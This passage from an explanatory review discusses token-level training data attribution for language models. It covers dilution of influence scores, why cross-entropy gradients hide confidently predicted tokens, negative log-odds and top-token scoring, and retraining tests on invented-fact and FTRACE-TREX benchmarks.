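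Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem extends beyond fine-tuning on a small set of facts and persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. These experiments did not test whether a heatmap divides a long passage's influence correctly among its tokens.

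## Later tests of whether the relevant tokens identify the right document

One way to test token scores is to use them for search. If the highest-scoring tokens reflect what the model learned, ranking documents by those tokens should put the documents that taught the model a fact above all others. Yu and colleagues ran this test on a benchmark of facts they had invented, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact.

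### Invented facts with known sources

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of made-up knowledge. In the function task, a new function returns the same answer for every input, and both its name and its answer are tokens the model had never seen. An AI model wrote the training documents in seven genres, including cheat sheets and annotated unit tests. In the routing task, a rule sends objects to the "Cedar" or "Birch" queue based on one property. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to Birch, whether or not it is torn, locked or heavy.

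The main runs used 50 facts, each taught by 1 to 50 documents. None of these documents contained the wording of the test queries. In some runs of the function task, the team added one distractor per document, a single line that copies the query's wording and ends in the right answer token but describes a different function. The team measured recall, which is the share of a fact's *N* documents that rank in the top *N*. A random ranking would score 0.01 or 0.02.

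On the function task, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 with one document per fact to 0.45 with 50. The recall of TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, fell from 0.88 to 0.07. Distractors reduced EK-FAC's recall more, to an average of 0.06.

BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and doesn't use the model. It found every correct document on both tasks, and at least 89% of them when there were distractors. The tasks were easy for BM25 because each function's name appears only in that function's own documents, but the gradient methods mostly missed this evidence in the text.

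### Dilution

Yu and colleagues blame much of this failure on dilution, in which many uninformative token scores obscure a few informative ones when a document gets a single score. Suppose, for example, that a document has 512 tokens. Ten relevant tokens score 4 each, and the other 502 have random scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The relevant tokens' scores add up to 40. The random scores partly cancel out, but their sum is still typically about √502 ≈ 22 above or below zero. An irrelevant document has only random scores, and about 4% of such documents will total more than 40, the average for a relevant one. In a pool of 50 relevant and 2,450 irrelevant documents, nearly 100 irrelevant documents will therefore score higher than the average relevant one.

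If only each document's ten highest scores count, the relevant document still totals about 40 and an irrelevant one about 24. The irrelevant total varies by less than 2 from one document to the next, so the two groups hardly ever overlap.

The ten relevant tokens in this example have the largest scores in the document, but together they account for only about 9% of its total absolute score. The sparsity ratio is 0.06, close to the 0.04 of a perfectly even spread. A few tokens can therefore contain the evidence while most of the influence, measured this way, is in other tokens. When Yu and colleagues describe causal evidence as localised, they mean that a few tokens identify the right document, not that those tokens carry most of the score.

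### Why cross-entropy hides confident predictions

Dilution is worse if the relevant tokens have low scores to begin with, and the usual training loss can cause this. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, and let *u* = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] be its log-odds. Cross-entropy is −log *p*, which equals log(1 + e⁻ᵘ). An alternative loss, the negative log-odds, is simply −*u*. Differentiating both with respect to the weights gives

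$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}=-\frac{e^{-u}}{1+e^{-u}}\,\nabla u=-(1-p)\,\nabla u=(1-p)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLO}}$$

The cross-entropy gradient points in the same direction as the log-odds gradient but is scaled by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's predicted probability. It is half the size of the log-odds gradient when *p* is 0.5 and a hundredth of the size when *p* is 0.99.

The factor matters a lot in this benchmark because the models were trained on each document 4 to 200 times. In the runs with distractors, the models assigned an average probability above 0.99 to the tokens of the fact documents and roughly 0.8 to those of the distractors. Cross-entropy therefore gave an average distractor token about 20 times as much weight as an average token from a fact document.

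The low cross-entropy scores for memorised sentences are correct under the 2023 study's definition of influence as the effect of one more copy. Another copy of a sentence the model has memorised changes the model very little. Log-odds scores do not shrink once the model has learned a fact, so they suit a search for the text it learned the fact from, but they do not estimate the effect of another copy.

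### Changing the loss and keeping the top tokens

Yu and colleagues tested two changes, separately and together. They switched the loss to negative log-odds, and they averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. They show the effect for one model, which was trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact, and they use the plain dot product of gradients. Recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with the top ten tokens, 0.35 with log-odds, and 1.00 with both.

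Averages over all the numbers of documents per fact show that the methods and tasks differ:

| Task | Method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | Dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
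| Functions with distractors | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Routing rules | Dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Routing rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Without distractors, the new loss alone solves the function task, because it gives the relevant tokens their full weight and the other tokens no longer obscure them. With distractors, much of the benefit of selecting the top ten tokens comes from correcting for length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a fact document about 240, so averaging over all tokens favours the distractor. Without any selection of tokens, adding up the log-odds scores instead of averaging them raises recall from 0.05 to 0.85 for the dot product and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC.

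The loss also determines which tokens score highest. For one document that taught a routing rule, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to irrelevant item names, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, the words for the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th. On the function task without distractors, answer tokens appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens at 5 to 11 times their normal rate with log-odds, but at only 0.2 to 1.3 times that rate with cross-entropy.

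The 2023 heatmaps used cross-entropy, so they may also have hidden relevant tokens. The effect was probably weaker, since Anthropic had not trained its models repeatedly on a few hundred short documents. But a pretrained model also assigns high probability to well-known facts, which people often use to test attribution.

Routing rules remained difficult even with both changes, and recall on them peaked when the score included more than ten tokens. Yu and colleagues infer that this task has more important tokens. Each document states its rule in a sentence and illustrates it with eight worked cases.

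### Removing documents and retraining

High recall shows that a method finds the documents that state a fact. To test whether the highly ranked documents affect the model, Yu and colleagues used FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of about 1.56 million training examples made from Wikipedia sentences. Its creators marked the examples that state each fact. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, and chose 50 facts that it had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest for those facts and retrained the model with eight random seeds. With nothing removed, retrained models correctly answered about 86% of the 50 questions about these facts.

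| How the team chose the examples to remove | Share of the marked examples removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples marked as stating the facts | 100% | 9 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| EK-FAC, cross-entropy, all tokens | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, cross-entropy, top ten | 17% | 34 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds, all tokens | 27% | 44 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds, top ten | 28% | 46 |

Changing the loss accounts for most of EK-FAC's improvement from 30 to 46 points. It also helped the other two gradient methods, increasing the fall from 8 to 40 points for TRAK and from 7 to 22 for the dot product. Selecting the top ten tokens had much less effect. Under log-odds, it sometimes improved the results and sometimes worsened them, by at most six points. How well a few tokens can represent a whole document therefore depends on the material.

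The results also make it less clear which documents count as relevant. Removing every example that states the facts barely hurt the model, while removing the examples EK-FAC selected, most of which do not state them, hurt it badly. With both changes, removing EK-FAC's selections also lowered the model's score by 14 points on other facts that involve the same relations, such as other people's birthplaces. According to Yu and colleagues, some of the highest-ranked examples teach the model what kind of answer a relation calls for. Such examples help the model answer even though they do not state the fact.

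Both experiments used fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about how concentrated influence is in pretraining data. The invented documents are also short, repetitive and synthetic, and each answer in that benchmark is a single token. Fine-tuning on them lowered the scores of the three models the team checked by between 16 and 30 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Choosing how many tokens to keep is also a problem. The team could see which cutoffs worked on the benchmark because the right documents were known, but in a real investigation nobody knows them.

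### Other scores for single tokens

The Bayesian influence functions of Kreer and colleagues avoid the gradient formula altogether. The score between token *s* of training sequence *i* and token *s′* of query *j* is

$$\text{BIF}(z_{i,s},z_{j,s'})=-\text{Cov}\big(\ell_{i,s}(w),\,\ell_{j,s'}(w)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on one token, and *w* is a set of weights sampled near those of the trained model. Adding up a training token's scores over the whole query gives one number per training token, as in the 2023 heatmaps, but this number reflects the token's role as a prediction target.

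For their illustrations, Kreer and colleagues turn the covariance into a correlation, which removes the effect of differences in how much each token's loss varies. This should partly offset the problem that log-odds addresses. The loss on a confidently predicted token hardly moves when the weights change slightly, so its covariance with anything is small, but its correlation can still be high.

Kreer and colleagues compared their scores with EK-FAC's on Pythia-2.8B, using 400 training sequences and a query from the 2023 study in which an assistant describes its objective function. The methods gave different results, and neither method's top sequences made immediate sense to a reader. Kreer and colleagues think the disagreement probably comes from the different definitions of a token's influence. If so, the two heatmaps could differ without either being wrong.

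They tested how well the methods' scores predict the effects of training for whole sequences, but not for individual tokens. They fine-tuned a much smaller Pythia model 100 times on random halves of a dataset and correlated the predicted losses with the real ones. The correlation was 0.11 for the Bayesian scores, 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for the dot product. They attribute the gap to how hard it is to sample weights well in language models. On image classifiers, their method roughly matched EK-FAC.

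Berdoz and colleagues score each training token by the absolute difference between its log-probabilities under their two oppositely trained copies of the model. When a small model wrote that ancient Rome was "centered on the city of Rome", the top training passage contained those exact words, which were the most strongly highlighted. For a generated battlefield story, the highlights fell on several instances of "I" and on words such as "flag" and "bullets".

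These highlights look sensible, but Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the tokens play a causal role. The score also has the same weakness as cross-entropy. A small change in the weights changes a token's log-probability by 1 − *p* times the change in its log-odds, where *p* is the token's probability, so tokens that the model already predicts with high probability tend to be highlighted faintly.

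### Factual support and word overlap

Highly ranked text often shares only part of a fact with the query. Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC to find the ten most influential sentences for facts that their Wikipedia-trained model had learned. Of these sentences, 66% named only one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team attributes the fragments to how it normalised the scores, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

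A sentence that mentions only one entity may still have helped the model. When the team removed the sentences that contained both entities, along with many that mentioned only a rarer entity, accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus fell by only about 3 percentage points. As on FTRACE-TREX, the model's answers depend only partly on the text that states the fact.

Gradient scores nevertheless measure more than shared words. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. They found that rankings based on different kinds of information, such as gradients and shared words, agreed little overall. Agreement varied by task but was stable across models. Where rankings did agree, shared words and quirks of the prompts appeared to be among the reasons. Low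 agreement does not show which ranking is right, so gradient scores and word searches are best treated as separate evidence.

### Consequences for tracing a model's behaviour

When tracing an answer to its training data, it is useful to report passages as well as documents, because a single score can hide a decisive sentence in a long document or favour a document only because it is short. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, token scores added about 45% to the running time of EK-FAC and the dot product on 2,500 documents, which is modest compared with the time needed to compute the gradients. Scoring the same text with both log-odds and cross-entropy is also useful. If a phrase has a strong score under log-odds and a weak one under cross-entropy, the model has probably already learned to predict it.

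A highlighted passage is a hypothesis, and the direct test is to edit or remove it and retrain the model. A fair test also needs several random seeds and a comparison run that removes unrelated text of the same length. On FTRACE-TREX, models retrained with nothing removed answered from 80% to 92% of the same 50 questions correctly, so a single run could easily suggest an effect that isn't there. If many documents contain the same fact, removing one passage may change nothing even though it contributed, so the test should remove all the passages containing that fact together.

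Repeating the pretraining of a large model for every question is impractical. Researchers can fine-tune the model or train a smaller one instead, but the results may not apply to the original pretraining. A check that takes less compute is to edit the passage and recompute its influence, as Grosse and colleagues did with their invented president. This shows which words the influence score depends on, but not whether the effect of training on the passage depends on them too.

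These gaps matter most when money or responsibility is at stake. Yu and colleagues say that document scores can be unreliable for uses such as protecting copyright and dividing credit fairly. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions may pick out the wrong data and lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame. A heatmap alone cannot settle a claim about credit or blame, because a highlighted sentence may have supplied the fact itself or only a turn of phrase that thousands of other texts share. Telling the difference requires training on edited versions of the sentence.
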